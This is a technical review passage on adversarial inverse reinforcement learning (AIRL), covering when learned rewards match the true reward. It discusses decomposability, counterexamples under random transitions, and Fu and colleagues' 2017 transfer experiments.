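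The example shows one action-dependent reward failing in one new environment, but every other action-dependent reward also fails in some environment. Suppose a learned reward assigns different values to two actions in the same state even when they lead to the same next state. If the transition law changes so that both actions always lead to that next state, an expert with a state-only true reward is indifferent between them, but an agent with the learned reward is not.

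The true reward must be state-only for the argument to hold, and Fu and colleagues assume this throughout their proofs. Without that assumption the theorem is false, because any true reward, even one that depends on actions, is disentangled with respect to itself.

Theorem 5.2 is also too strict in ruling out all dependence on the next state. Potential shaping that takes the actual next state as an input preserves the optimal policy under every transition law, so a state-only reward shaped in this way is disentangled even though it depends on s'. AIRL's score f is an example, because under the conditions of Theorem C.1 it is the true reward shaped by V*, plus a constant. A user who kept all of f and evaluated it on the next states that occur in the new environment would get the same policy as one who kept only g.

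### When states are not linked

Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, decomposability is necessary as well as sufficient for recovering a state-only reward. If some states are not linked, the states fall into separate groups with no links between them, and a function Δ can take a different constant value on each group. All the states that the agent can reach from s in one step belong to the same group, so γΔ(s') depends only on s. Then δ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s') also depends only on s, and adding it to g gives another state-only reward that fits the demonstrations. The two rewards differ by more than a constant, because δ is at least (1 − γ) times the largest Δ in states where Δ is largest, and at most (1 − γ) times the smallest Δ in states where Δ is smallest.

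Gleave and Toyer's simplest example is a cycle of two states, where A always leads to B and B always leads to A. Neither state can reach both in one step, so Δ(A) and Δ(B) are free. Any rewards fit the behaviour, because the agent has no choice to make. Allowing it to stay in either state makes the process decomposable.

The second example is a grid coloured like a checkerboard, in which every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell of the other colour. All white cells are linked to each other, and so are all black cells, but no white cell is linked to a black one. With γ = 0.9, setting Δ = 1 on white cells and Δ = 0 on black cells adds 1 to the reward on every white cell and subtracts 0.9 on every black cell. An agent that starts on white gains 1, then loses 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, then gains 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1 whatever route it takes. An agent that starts on black gains a total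 of 0 on any route, so the change gives neither agent a reason to move differently.

The learned reward causes problems if it is given to an agent that can stand still. Suppose the true reward is 1 on a single black goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The altered reward is 0.1 on the goal and 1 on every white cell, so the agent earns more by standing on any white cell than on the goal. A "stay" action in the training grid would have ruled this reward out. So would a single edge cell where walking into the wall leaves the agent in place, because one link between the colours is enough to join the two groups.

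States that the agent can never enter cause a milder problem. Kang separately requires every state to be the successor of some state, although a process that violates this requirement already fails decomposability as defined above. If episodes begin in a state to which the agent never returns, h can take any value there, and so can g. The resulting error in g doesn't affect the original task, because the agent collects that state's reward once whatever it does, but it could matter in a new environment where the agent can return to the state.

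### Text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a deterministic decision process. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token, and a text that contains the end token no longer changes. The states form a tree. The text "The cat" can only have come from "The", so it is linked only to texts that differ from it in the last token, such as "The dog".

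Here Δ can take a separate value for each set of siblings, so g is almost entirely undetermined. With γ = 0.9, for example, g could be 1 higher at the unfinished text "The", 1.11 lower at each unfinished text one token longer, and 0.11 lower per step at the finished text "The", which repeats for ever. Every way of continuing from "The" then loses, after discounting, what the agent gained there, so the agent's choices stay the same. The analyst can choose g freely at every unfinished text and still find values of h, and rewards for the finished texts, that match the demonstrations.

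The result is very different if the end token is described as leading from every text to one shared final state, as in *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026). Each unfinished text can then reach both its continuations and the final state, which links all of these states to one another and leaves out only the initial prompt. The theorem's argument then determines g at every unfinished text after the prompt, as long as the training data include the step into the final state, but AIRL's data often stop just before that step.

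This convention also means that a reward for the quality of the finished answer would break the state-only condition. An agent collects r(s) at a given text whether or not it stops there, so such a reward would have to depend on the action of stopping.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, applied the AIRL discriminator to a process of this kind. Each state is the question and the reasoning steps so far, and each action is a whole reasoning step. They used the discriminator's log-odds as a reward for each step, without splitting the score into g and h, both to help train the model and to rank candidate solutions. Training with this reward and a reward for correct final answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5. The log-odds can be useful without identifying a unique reward, so this result is not evidence for or against the recovery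 theorem.

### Moving objects and standard benchmarks

Physical control tasks raise a similar difficulty. For example, the state of an object on a line may consist of its position x and velocity v. In one time step of length τ, the object moves to x + τv, and the agent's push changes only its velocity. All states reachable from a given state in one step therefore have the same position, so no link joins two different positions. For any function φ of position, adding φ(x) − γφ(x + τv) to g leaves the behaviour unchanged. The added term is state-only because the current position and velocity determine the next position. A simulation that updates the velocity first has the same problem, with x − τv in place of x.

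The practical harm may be small, because the added term remains potential shaping in any new environment where the object still moves to x + τv, for example after a change in its mass. The learned reward would then transfer even though the true reward was not recovered. This calculation does not settle whether realistic simulators are decomposable, because they also have collisions and often run several physics steps per action.

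Fu and colleagues state, without giving an argument, that every environment in their experiments is decomposable. Gleave and Toyer report that they could not determine whether standard benchmarks satisfy the condition, such as Atari games and tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot control. Later authors proposed a rank condition in its place.

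## The first experiments on recovery and transfer, 2017

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on small random decision processes and on simulated physical tasks. They trained each expert on a known reward, then gave AIRL only the expert's demonstrations. On the small problems, they compared the learned reward with the true one. On the physical tasks, they trained a new agent on the learned reward and measured its return, the total true reward it collected.

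### Small problems with a known reward

The small problems had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1 and actions in other states earned nothing, so the true reward depended only on the state. Every episode began in state 1. Fu and colleagues stored g and h as tables, so neural network architecture could not limit what AIRL learned.

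They ran AIRL once with a g that depended only on the state and once with a g that also depended on the action. They then shifted all the rewards to the same mean, which removes the constant that the recovery theorem leaves free. The state-only g matched the true reward, while the state-action g was a shaped advantage. They showed this in a colour-coded picture of the rewards and did not report a numerical error. A nearly perfect policy can come with a visibly imperfect reward. For a different problem of the same size, econirl's *AIRL*, a page of software documentation, reports a normalised reward error of 0.10 in a run whose policy was only 0.006 away from the expert's in total variation distance.

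Fu and colleagues next drew a new transition matrix and trained a policy on each learned reward. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, but the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random. An advantage used as a reward should do about this badly, because an agent trained on it keeps the expert's old action probabilities. Under the new transitions the same actions lead to different states, so on average the old preferences do no better than random ones.

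### Whether the small test met the theorem's conditions

Each row of a transition matrix lists the probabilities of the next states after one action in one state. If Fu and colleagues filled the rows with random probabilities, the transitions were stochastic, and their theorem doesn't cover the test because it assumes deterministic transitions. If they instead drew a single next state for each state and action, every row contains one 1 and fifteen 0s, and the theorem could apply. The phrase "randomly drawn transition matrices" could mean either, but random probabilities seem the more natural reading.

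The public material does not settle the question. SourcePulse's *inverse_rl by justinjfu* lists a code repository under Fu's name. The repository's README, *Implementations for imitation learning / IRL algorithms in RLLAB*, covers GAIL, guided cost learning and a tabular maximum-entropy method. Its only worked example is Pendulum, a simple control task, and it does not mention the random decision processes. The supplementary web page by Fu, Luo and Levine describes only the physical transfer tasks.

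Deterministic transitions would not have guaranteed recovery either. With 16 states and 4 actions, a process has 64 next states to draw. If each draw is independent and uniform, about 23% of the resulting processes contain a state that no action leads to. Such a state has no link to any other, so decomposability fails. Fu and colleagues do not say how they ruled this out.

Stochastic transitions with no zero probabilities would satisfy decomposability automatically, because every state could reach every other in one step. But the choice of action would then hardly matter. If each row of transition probabilities is 16 uniform random numbers divided by their sum, the discount factor is 0.9 and the entropy weight is 1, a soft-optimal expert would typically choose its best action about 26% of the time and its worst about 24%. It would take a great many demonstrations to distinguish this expert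 from an agent acting at random. A much smaller entropy weight would make the expert favor its best action more strongly, but Fu and colleagues report neither the weight nor the discount factor for this test.

If the transitions were stochastic, the match between g and the true reward is an empirical result that the theorem does not explain. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage in stochastic environments, but they prove nothing about g in that case.

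### A moved wall and a disabled ant

In the first physical task, a point moved through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal. During training, a wall forced it to go round on the left. For the test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall so that the point had to go round on the right.

The second task changes the agent's body. The expert is a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked.

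They trained new policies in the changed environments on rewards from AIRL and from the trajectory discriminator, which they call GAN-GCL. For comparison, they also trained a policy on the true reward and transferred a GAIL policy without retraining it. Fu and colleagues report these mean returns over five runs, where higher is better:

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
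| Trajectory discriminator, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action g | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only g | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL performed almost as well as the true reward and was the only learned method that reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

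On the ant, state-only AIRL was the only learned method that produced forward movement. The expert had run sideways, but the retrained ant turned its body and crawled with its hind legs. On a scale where the transferred GAIL policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 100, state-only AIRL scores 98 in the maze but only 51 on the ant.

The GAIL policy is a weak comparison because it was not trained in the new environment. State-action AIRL, which did train a policy there, is a fairer one, but it still failed on both tasks. In the maze it did slightly worse than the transferred GAIL policy.

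Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself, because the trajectory discriminator failed with both kinds of reward. Fu and colleagues explain that it performed poorly even in the original environments, so its transfer scores are weak evidence about whether its rewards could have transferred. The comparison does not isolate the contribution of the shaping term h, which would require a version of AIRL with the same state-only g but no h.

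### Return and reward recovery

Under the theorem, g should equal the true reward plus a constant. The physical tasks measured return after retraining, but a high return does not establish this equality, because a wrong reward can also produce one. In the maze, many different rewards would lead an agent round the wall as long as they favoured the goal.

With an entropy bonus, an agent trained on a wrong reward can collect more of the true reward than an agent trained on the true reward itself. In the two-room example with γ = 0.9, an agent trained on a reward gap of 2 spends 86% of its time in room B, the room with the higher reward, compared with 71% for an agent trained on the true gap of 1.

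A low return is equally hard to interpret. The ant's return of 130.3 could reflect an error in g, or the learned reward could have been harder to optimise than the true one. Fu and colleagues did not compare the two reward functions on this task. They plotted the learned reward for the maze and observed little shaping, but did not plot the true reward beside it. Only the small tabular test compared a learned reward directly with the true one.

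The experiments also covered a narrow range of environments, with only one new transition law for each physical task. The results are good evidence that state-only AIRL can transfer to a substantially changed environment, but much weaker evidence that it recovered the true reward.

### Design choices that affect recovery

In the physical tasks, g was a linear function, a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, and h was a two-layer neural network. Making g linear makes it harder for shaping to leak into it, because most functions of the state are not linear. It also assumes that the true reward is linear, which the theorem does not require. A linear function of position, for example, rises steadily in one direction, so it cannot peak at a goal in the middle of a maze. Fu and colleagues do not list the inputs to g, however, and these might have included something more useful,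 such as the distance to the goal.

A linear g does not remove all the ambiguity either. For the object moving on a line, the undetermined part of g was φ(x) − γφ(x + τv). If φ(x) = kx, this is

(1 − γ)kx − γτkv,

which is itself linear in x and v. The restriction therefore rules out curved choices of φ but leaves k free, provided that g receives both position and velocity.

Another choice concerned the discriminator's training data. Fu and colleagues observed that a reward learned against the current policy can "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies. Once the policy stops entering a bad region, its new samples no longer include that region, and little in the training data keeps the discriminator's score there low. This may not affect the current policy, but a new agent trained from scratch will enter the region and may find a high reward there.

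To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator against policy samples from the previous 20 iterations. They describe this as only a partial remedy, and using old samples complicates the identity f = A*. Suppose the current policy already matches the expert, but some stored samples come from worse policies. The best discriminator then outputs more than 1/2 on transitions that the worse policies seldom made. If the formula for D still uses the current policy's π(a|s), f is higher than the expert's log-probability on those transitions. The identity holds again only after samples from the matching policy have replaced all the old ones.

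The experts in the physical tasks may not have met the theorem's first condition, soft optimality. Fu and colleagues trained them with trust region policy optimisation, and the policies in these experiments were Gaussian, so their action probabilities followed a bell curve. A soft-optimal policy is Gaussian only if Q* is a quadratic function of the action.

The entropy weight also varied, from 1.0 in the maze to 0.1 in the ant task. If the ant expert was soft-optimal with a weight of 0.1, a perfect run of AIRL would recover ten times the true reward, because the discriminator assumes a weight of 1.

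### The cost of a state-only reward in imitation

Fu and colleagues also ran AIRL as a plain imitation method, with no change of environment. Each algorithm received 50 expert demonstrations, and the mean returns over five runs were:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator | −670.7 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −261.5 |
| GAIL | 1642.8 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | −226.0 |
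| AIRL, state-action g | 1839.8 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | −204.7 |
| AIRL, state-only g | 891.9 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | −221.5 |
| Expert | 1811.2 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | −179.6 |
| Random policy | −988.4 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −654.5 |

State-action AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well overall. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that inferring a reward is slow and indirect when the only goal is to copy behaviour. GAIL did better on the ant and AIRL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The paper does not report the spread across the five runs, so it is hard to tell whether these differences are due to chance.

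The state-only restriction lowered AIRL's return on all four tasks. The drop was small on Swimmer, but on HalfCheetah the return fell from 1839.8 to 891.9. State-only AIRL closed 67% of the gap between the random policy and the expert on HalfCheetah, while state-action AIRL slightly exceeded the expert's return.

This loss would be surprising if all the theorem's conditions held, because a state-only g and a suitable h could then reproduce the expert's advantage exactly. The loss may have occurred because the true reward depended on the action. The usual HalfCheetah reward is forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort, and a state-only g cannot represent such a penalty directly. The usual ant reward includes a similar penalty, which might also explain part of the shortfall in the transfer test. Fu and colleagues do not give their reward formulas or test this explanation. The linear form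 of g could also have contributed.

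## Why a matched policy can hide a wrong reward when transitions are random

Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL recovers the reward covers only deterministic transitions, a restriction they describe as a simplification. Their Theorem 5.1, which does not require deterministic transitions, guarantees that if a state-only reward reproduces the expert's policy under a decomposable transition law, it also gives the right policy under every other law.

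When transitions are random, a learner can match the expert perfectly, with unlimited data, and still learn a reward that produces different behaviour in other environments.

### The faulty step in Theorem 5.1

Suppose a learned reward r'(s) and the true reward r(s) have the same soft-optimal policy. Write V' for the value function of the learned reward, and let δ = r' − r and Δ = V' − V*. The two rewards share a policy, so they share a soft advantage:

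r'(s) + γE[V'(s')] − V'(s) = r(s) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s).

Rearranging gives

δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s,a] for every state s and every action a.

Fu and colleagues derive the same equation, with φ for δ and f for −Δ: φ(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s). This f is different from the discriminator's score. They conclude from the equation that f must have the same value at every state that can follow s.

With deterministic transitions the conclusion is correct, because each average is over a single next state.

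With random transitions, the equation only implies that the average E[Δ(s')|s,a] is the same for every action a. Suppose one action always leads to a state where Δ is 0, and another leads with equal probability to a state where Δ is 1 or a state where Δ is −1. Both averages are 0, but Δ differs across the three linked states. The proof therefore doesn't apply, because it requires Δ to be equal at linked states before it can extend that equality along chains of links.

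The paper's Lemma B.1, which handles the chains, is valid even for random transitions. But it requires an equation to hold for each possible next state, and the proof of Theorem 5.1 shows only that averages over those states are equal.

### A counterexample with three states

Take three states, x, y and z. In each, action 1 leads to y, and action 2 leads to x or z with probability 1/2 each. The agent can reach all three states in one step from any state, so decomposability holds. The true reward is −1 in x, 0 in y and 1 in z.

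The current state does not affect where the agent goes next, so V*(s) = r(s) + C for some constant C. Action 1 leads to an expected value of C. Action 2 leads to ½(C − 1) + ½(C + 1), which is also C. The agent is indifferent and chooses each action half the time.

An agent whose reward is 0 in every state is also indifferent, so it behaves identically. The zero reward is state-only and reproduces the expert's policy, so by Theorem 5.1 it should work under every transition law. But if action 2 is changed so that it always leads to z, the agent with the true reward prefers action 2, because Q*(s,2) − Q*(s,1) = γ(V*(z) − V*(y)) = γ. It chooses action 2 with odds of e^γ to 1, or a probability of 0.71 when γ = 0.9. The agent with the zero reward still chooses both actions equally often. The average true reward per step is 0.71 for the agent with the true reward and 0.50 for the agent with the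 zero reward.

Every multiple of (−1, 0, 1) fits, including the zero reward and (1, 0, −1), which is the exact opposite of the true reward.

AIRL reaches its exact optimum in this process. The score has to equal log ½ on every possible transition, and g = log ½ with h = 0 achieves this, so the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. This solution is unique up to shifts by a constant, because every state can follow every other, so h must be the same in all three, and then g must be too. Under the learned reward, therefore, no state is better than any other. The true reward and value function would not produce the required score, because γh(s') would vary with where action 2 happened to lead.

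Nothing in the training run would reveal that the reward is wrong. The learner's policy equals the expert's, so it earns the same return and the discriminator cannot distinguish their transitions.

The problem does not depend on equal probabilities, which only simplify the arithmetic. Suppose action 2 leads to x with probability 0.3 and to z with probability 0.7. Its expected reward on arrival is now 0.4, so the expert chooses it with probability 0.59 when γ = 0.9. AIRL can still reach its exact optimum, because y follows only action 1, while x and z follow only action 2. But that optimum forces h(x) = h(z). The solution, up to a constant, is g = 0.4 in both x and z and 0 in y, so AIRL rates the worst state as highly as the best one.

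If action 2 later leads only to x, an agent trained on g still chooses it 59% of the time, compared with 29% for an agent with the true reward. The agent trained on g gets an average true reward of −0.59 per step, which is worse than the −0.50 it would get by acting at random.

### The exact condition for a state-only reward

Cao and colleagues published the correct condition in 2021. Let T(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, with one row per current state, and let a₀ be any fixed action. A state-only reward that explains the policy is unique up to a constant if and only if the only vectors that every matrix T(a) − T(a₀) maps to zero are constant vectors.

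This is the equation between averages in matrix form. With Δ written as a vector, row s of (T(a) − T(a₀))Δ is E[Δ(s')|s,a] − E[Δ(s')|s,a₀].

Kang derives the same requirement from the AIRL score and calls it a completeness condition. When transitions are random, the most one can generally ask is that the score equal the soft advantage on average over next states:

g(s) + γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s) = r(s) + γE[V*(s')|s,a] − V*(s).

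With Δ = h − V* and δ = g − r, this again becomes δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s,a]. Neither δ(s) nor Δ(s) depends on the action, so the average of Δ over next states can't either. The transition law is complete if constant functions are the only ones whose average over next states is the same for every action, in every state. If the law is complete, Δ is a constant c, and substituting gives δ = (1 − γ)c, as in the deterministic theorem.

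If the law is not complete, some non-constant Δ has the same average under every action. The equation then defines a δ that depends only on the state, and adding it to r leaves the expert's policy unchanged. This δ is not constant either, by the bounds for unlinked states in the deterministic case.

Kang stresses that the reward can be ambiguous even when the next-state probabilities depend on the action. This happens in the three-state process, where the two actions never lead to the same state.

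Completeness and decomposability are the same condition when transitions are deterministic, but completeness is stronger when they are random. Decomposability is still necessary, because a Δ that is constant within each unlinked group still has the same average for every action.

To show that decomposability is not sufficient, Cao and colleagues describe a process with a single action, in which any state can follow any other. All the states are linked, but the expert has no choices to make, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward.

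Fu and colleagues do not specify whether the agent must use different actions to reach two linked states. Cao and colleagues remark that the condition "on some interpretations is insufficient for the result to hold". Requiring different actions would exclude the single-action process but not the three-state one, where the agent reaches y with action 1 and the other two states with action 2. All three states therefore remain linked under the stricter definition.

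Cao and colleagues also give a simpler test. For each state, it compares the number of possible next states with the number of actions that have linearly independent next-state probabilities. If they are equal in every state, the analyst can combine the equations for different actions to isolate each next state. Decomposability is then necessary and sufficient, as in the deterministic case.

The three-state process fails this test because it has only two actions for three possible next states. Adding a third action that always leads to x would make it pass. But the test is stricter than necessary, because equations from different states can be combined. Suppose action 2 always leads to z when the agent is in x, and nothing else changes. The two actions in x then give Δ(y) = Δ(z), and the two in y give Δ(y) = ½(Δ(x) + Δ(z)). Together, these equations make all three values equal, even though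 y and z still have only two actions for three next states.

Gleave and Toyer avoid the error by restricting the theorem. They prove that two state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by a constant if the transitions are deterministic and decomposable and γ is positive. Their proof starts with random transitions and rewards of any form, and adds each assumption only when it is needed. Without assuming deterministic transitions, they show that the expected value of the second reward equals the expected value of the first after shaping. They then assume determinism to remove the expectations, a step that Fu and colleagues took without that assumption.

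The restriction applies only to the environment where the expert acted. A reward known up to a constant gives the right policy in new environments, whether or not their transitions are random.

### Experts with a deadline

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a related problem in which the expert acts for a fixed number of steps. They distinguish learning only which whole trajectories the expert prefers, among those with the same starting state, from learning the reward of every state-action pair up to one overall constant.

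With deterministic transitions and a single starting state, the expert's behaviour always reveals its preferences over trajectories, because the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Recovering individual rewards also requires enough variety among the possible trajectories. Kim and colleagues consider processes in which the agent can eventually get from any state-action pair to any other. For these processes, the individual rewards are recoverable over a long enough horizon if and only if the process is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single state in which the agent can stay put makes the process aperiodic. Kim and colleagues recommend that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze use a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

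This result is stronger than the AIRL theorem because it allows the reward to depend on the action and does not require the process to be decomposable. The deadline provides the additional information. The reward function stays the same, but the expert's last choice depends only on the immediate reward, and its earlier choices depend on progressively more of the future.

In an example from Cao and colleagues, the agent can move from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The process has cycles of two and three steps, so it is aperiodic, and a deadline of seven steps is enough to recover the reward. Without a deadline, not even a state-only reward is recoverable, because only B leads to A and B leads nowhere else, which leaves A with no link to the other states. AIRL cannot use a deadline in this way, because it assumes that the expert's policy does not change over time.

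Kim and colleagues give a counterexample with random transitions. Every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The expert cannot influence where it goes, so it acts uniformly at random, just as it would with a constant reward. These transitions are decomposable, so the example also refutes Theorem 5.1, although they present it for a different purpose.

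Kim and colleagues criticize a common formula, which Fu and colleagues use to derive AIRL. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. In an example with 16 states and no discounting, the expert spends one step in 16 in the better state, because no policy can make reaching that state more likely. The formula implies that the expert spends 99.9% of its time there. Kim and colleagues leave open when rewards can be recovered under random transitions.

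Cao and colleagues extend the deadline result to random transitions and to a known final reward. For every possible sequence of actions, they list the agent's expected discounted time in each state. Provided that the agent could be in any state by the end, the reward is recoverable if and only if there are as many linearly independent lists as there are states.

The three-state process fails this test as well, so a deadline does not make its reward recoverable. An agent that starts in y can expect to spend equal time in x and z whatever it does, so only two of the lists can be independent. Direct calculation gives the same result. With no final reward, the value of a state with t steps left is r(s) plus a constant that depends only on t, so the expert is indifferent at every step.

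### Counting equations

In a process with n states and k actions, completeness requires k − 1 equalities in each state, or n(k − 1) equations in total. The unknowns are the n values of Δ, but the equations never fix their overall level, so only n − 1 differences remain to be determined. Two actions already give n equations for these n − 1 unknowns.

If the next-state distributions are independent draws from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution over all probability vectors, completeness holds with probability 1, because it can fail only if certain determinants are exactly zero. The three-state process also has more equations (three) than unknowns (two), but its transitions are identical from every state, so all three equations are the same.

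The small random problems in the 2017 AIRL paper had 16 states and 4 actions, which gives 48 equations for 15 unknowns. If the transition matrices were stochastic, with all their entries random, the expert's policy almost certainly determined the state-only reward. Such a test could hardly have exposed the flaw in Theorem 5.1. (It would still leave the question of whether AIRL's discriminator can find the reward that the policy determines.)

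Environments that people design or study are rarely random in this sense, and their structure can make many of the equations redundant. For example, suppose a gambler can choose only among fair bets, and the state is the gambler's wealth w. The expected wealth after a bet is w whatever the stake, so Δ(w) = bw satisfies every equation, and adding (1 − γ)bw to the reward does not change the gambler's choices. An observer may be able to infer the gambler's attitude to risk from those choices, but not whether the gambler prefers to be rich or poor. The three-state process is a small version of this problem, with y as the safe option and x and z as the outcomes of a fair bet. The ambiguity would disappear if the house had an edge and the gambler could stake 0, 1 or 2 units.

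Variables that the expert cannot influence cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the state consists of an investor's holdings and a share price, and the investor trades too little to move the price. Any function Δ of the price alone then has the same average under every action, so the analyst cannot tell whether the investor's reward includes a bonus for high prices in themselves. The bonus is harmless while the agent cannot move the price, but it would matter if a large fund, whose trades do move the price, adopted the learned reward.

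Random disturbances can also link states without adding any information about the reward. In the checkerboard grid, every action moves the agent to a cell of the other colour, so the white cells have no link to the black ones. If the agent instead fails to move 10% of the time, whichever action it chooses, a white cell can lead to itself or to a black neighbour. All the cells are then linked, and decomposability holds.

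But the expert has no control over these failures. If Δ is 1 on white cells and 0 on black ones, its average over next states is 0.1 from any white cell and 0.9 from any black cell, whatever the action. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.91 to the reward on white cells and subtracting 0.81 on black cells therefore leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. Accidental staying makes the grid decomposable, as a deliberate "stay" action would, but only the deliberate action would rule out this change to the reward.

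The same reasoning covers any process in which, with a fixed probability ε, the agent's action has no effect and the next state is chosen in a way that does not depend on it. Subtracting the transition probabilities of two actions cancels this noise and leaves 1 − ε times their difference in the noise-free process. If the noise-free process is deterministic, completeness therefore holds exactly when that process is decomposable, so links that exist only because of the noise do not count.

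A process can also satisfy the condition so narrowly that the condition is of little practical use. Cao and colleagues point out that the stability of the recovered reward depends on how well conditioned the equations are, which is roughly how far they are from being redundant. For example, the three-state process with equal probabilities for action 2 could be given a third action that leads to x with probability 0.49 and to z with probability 0.51. The law is then complete, so exact knowledge of the policy determines the reward.

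The only evidence about the gap between x and z, however, is the expert's slight preference for action 3 over action 2. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of that preference are 0.018, which the analyst must divide by 0.009 to get the true gap of 2. The expert chooses each action about a third of the time, so an estimate of the gap from 18,500 observed choices would have a standard error of about 2, as large as the gap itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 1.85 million choices.

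## Why the discriminator cannot fit the expert when transitions are random

In the three-state process, AIRL's discriminator fits the expert perfectly but yields the wrong reward, because the transition law fails the completeness condition. Separately, when transitions are random, the discriminator's form can prevent AIRL from finding the reward even if the expert's policy determines it completely.

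### One score for two actions

At the exact optimum, the score f must equal the expert's soft advantage A*(s,a) on every possible transition. With a state-only g, the score is g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), which depends on the current and next states but not on the action. When transitions are deterministic, the score doesn't need to depend on the action, because two actions that lead from s to the same next state have the same Q-value under a state-only reward, and so the same advantage.

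Gleave and Toyer point out that f cannot in general equal the advantage when transitions are random. Suppose actions a and b can both lead from s to s', but with different probabilities. Their advantages generally differ, but f has only one value for (s, s'), so it cannot equal both. This applies to any function of s and s', so larger networks for g and h would not help.

Kang notes that the score depends on which next state occurs, through the term γh(s'), while the advantage averages over next states. If one action can lead to two different states, an exact fit requires h to be equal in both, even when one is far more valuable than the other. Kang calls this mismatch a realizability gap and separates it from the identification gap, which completeness would close. The three-state process has only the identification gap.

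If g could depend on the action, an exact fit would always be possible, with g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) and h = 0. But if every action can lead to every state, an exact fit requires h to be constant, so g must equal the expert's log-probabilities plus a constant. This g is the entangled reward, which only encourages imitating the expert. The split between reward and shaping is therefore unique up to that constant, whereas a state-action g leaves it arbitrary under deterministic transitions.

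Fu and colleagues prove f = A* for a discriminator whose score takes the state and the action as inputs. They then apply the result to the structured score. This step is valid for deterministic transitions, which their recovery theorem assumes, but not for random ones.

### The score as a single-sample estimate

For stochastic environments, Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f as a single-sample estimate of A*. The idea is reasonable, because the true reward and value function do give a score with the right average:

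E[r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s) | s,a] = A*(s,a).

If f satisfied E[f|s,a] = A*(s,a), it would score individual transitions too high or too low depending on which next state occurred, but the errors would average to zero over many repetitions of the same action in the same state. Under completeness, a state-only g would then equal the true reward plus a constant.

AIRL's training does not enforce the condition, however. Suppose the learner's policy already equals the expert's. Each transition then appears equally often with both labels, so its contribution to the cross-entropy loss is −log D − log(1 − D). Writing u = f − log π(a|s), this equals

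2 log(2 cosh(u/2)),

which is smallest when u = 0 and is about 2 log 2 + u²/4 when u is small. The loss therefore penalises the error on each transition separately, before any averaging. For a given state and action, the average squared error is

E[(f − A*)²] = (E[f] − A*)² + γ² Var(h(s')).

The first term on the right is zero when the single-sample condition holds. The second penalises any h whose value differs between the possible outcomes of an action. The true value function usually differs between them, so the loss pushes h away from it.

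Kang analyses the same extra term in a different method, which fits Q-values by minimising a squared error computed from one observed next state. Econometricians and machine-learning researchers call this double-sampling bias. More data does not remove it. Drawing two independent next states after the same state and action would remove it, but a fixed record of behaviour does not contain such pairs.

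### Two rooms with unreliable buttons

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in the two rooms. The rewards and discount factor stay at r(A) = 0, r(B) = 1 and γ = 0.5, but each button now works only 80% of the time. Button 2 leads to B with probability 0.8 and to A with probability 0.2, and button 1 does the reverse.

As before, V*(B) = V*(A) + 1. Pressing button 2 raises the chance of reaching B by 0.6, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 more than pressing button 1. The expert therefore presses button 2 with probability e^0.3/(1 + e^0.3) = 0.574. An analyst who knows the transition law can divide the log-odds of 0.3 by 0.5 × 0.6 to recover the true gap of 1. The process also passes the rank test of Cao and colleagues, because its two actions have linearly independent transition probabilities over the two next states. Any failure must therefore come from the discriminator.

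We now fix the learner's policy at the expert's and find the g and h that minimise the discriminator's loss. The table compares the score an exact fit requires, the score the true reward and value function would give, and the best score AIRL can represent.

| Button pressed | Room reached | Share of transitions | Score required | Score from r and V* | Best score for AIRL | D at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
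| 2 | B | 46% | −0.554 | −0.454 | −0.601 | 0.49 |
| 2 | A | 11% | −0.554 | −0.954 | −0.779 | 0.44 |
| 1 | A | 34% | −0.854 | −0.954 | −0.779 | 0.52 |
| 1 | B | 9% | −0.854 | −0.454 | −0.601 | 0.56 |

The required score depends only on the button, which AIRL's score cannot take into account. AIRL's score can depend on the current room and the room reached, but including the current room would not improve the fit because the expert behaves identically in both rooms. The best score for reaching B is therefore a compromise between the values that the two buttons require, weighted towards button 2 because most arrivals in B come from pressing it.

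The best scores for the two rooms differ by 0.178. This difference equals γ(h(B) − h(A)), so h is 0.356 higher in B than in A. Since the score does not vary with the current room, g − h is constant, and the recovered reward gap is also 0.356, while the true gap is 1.

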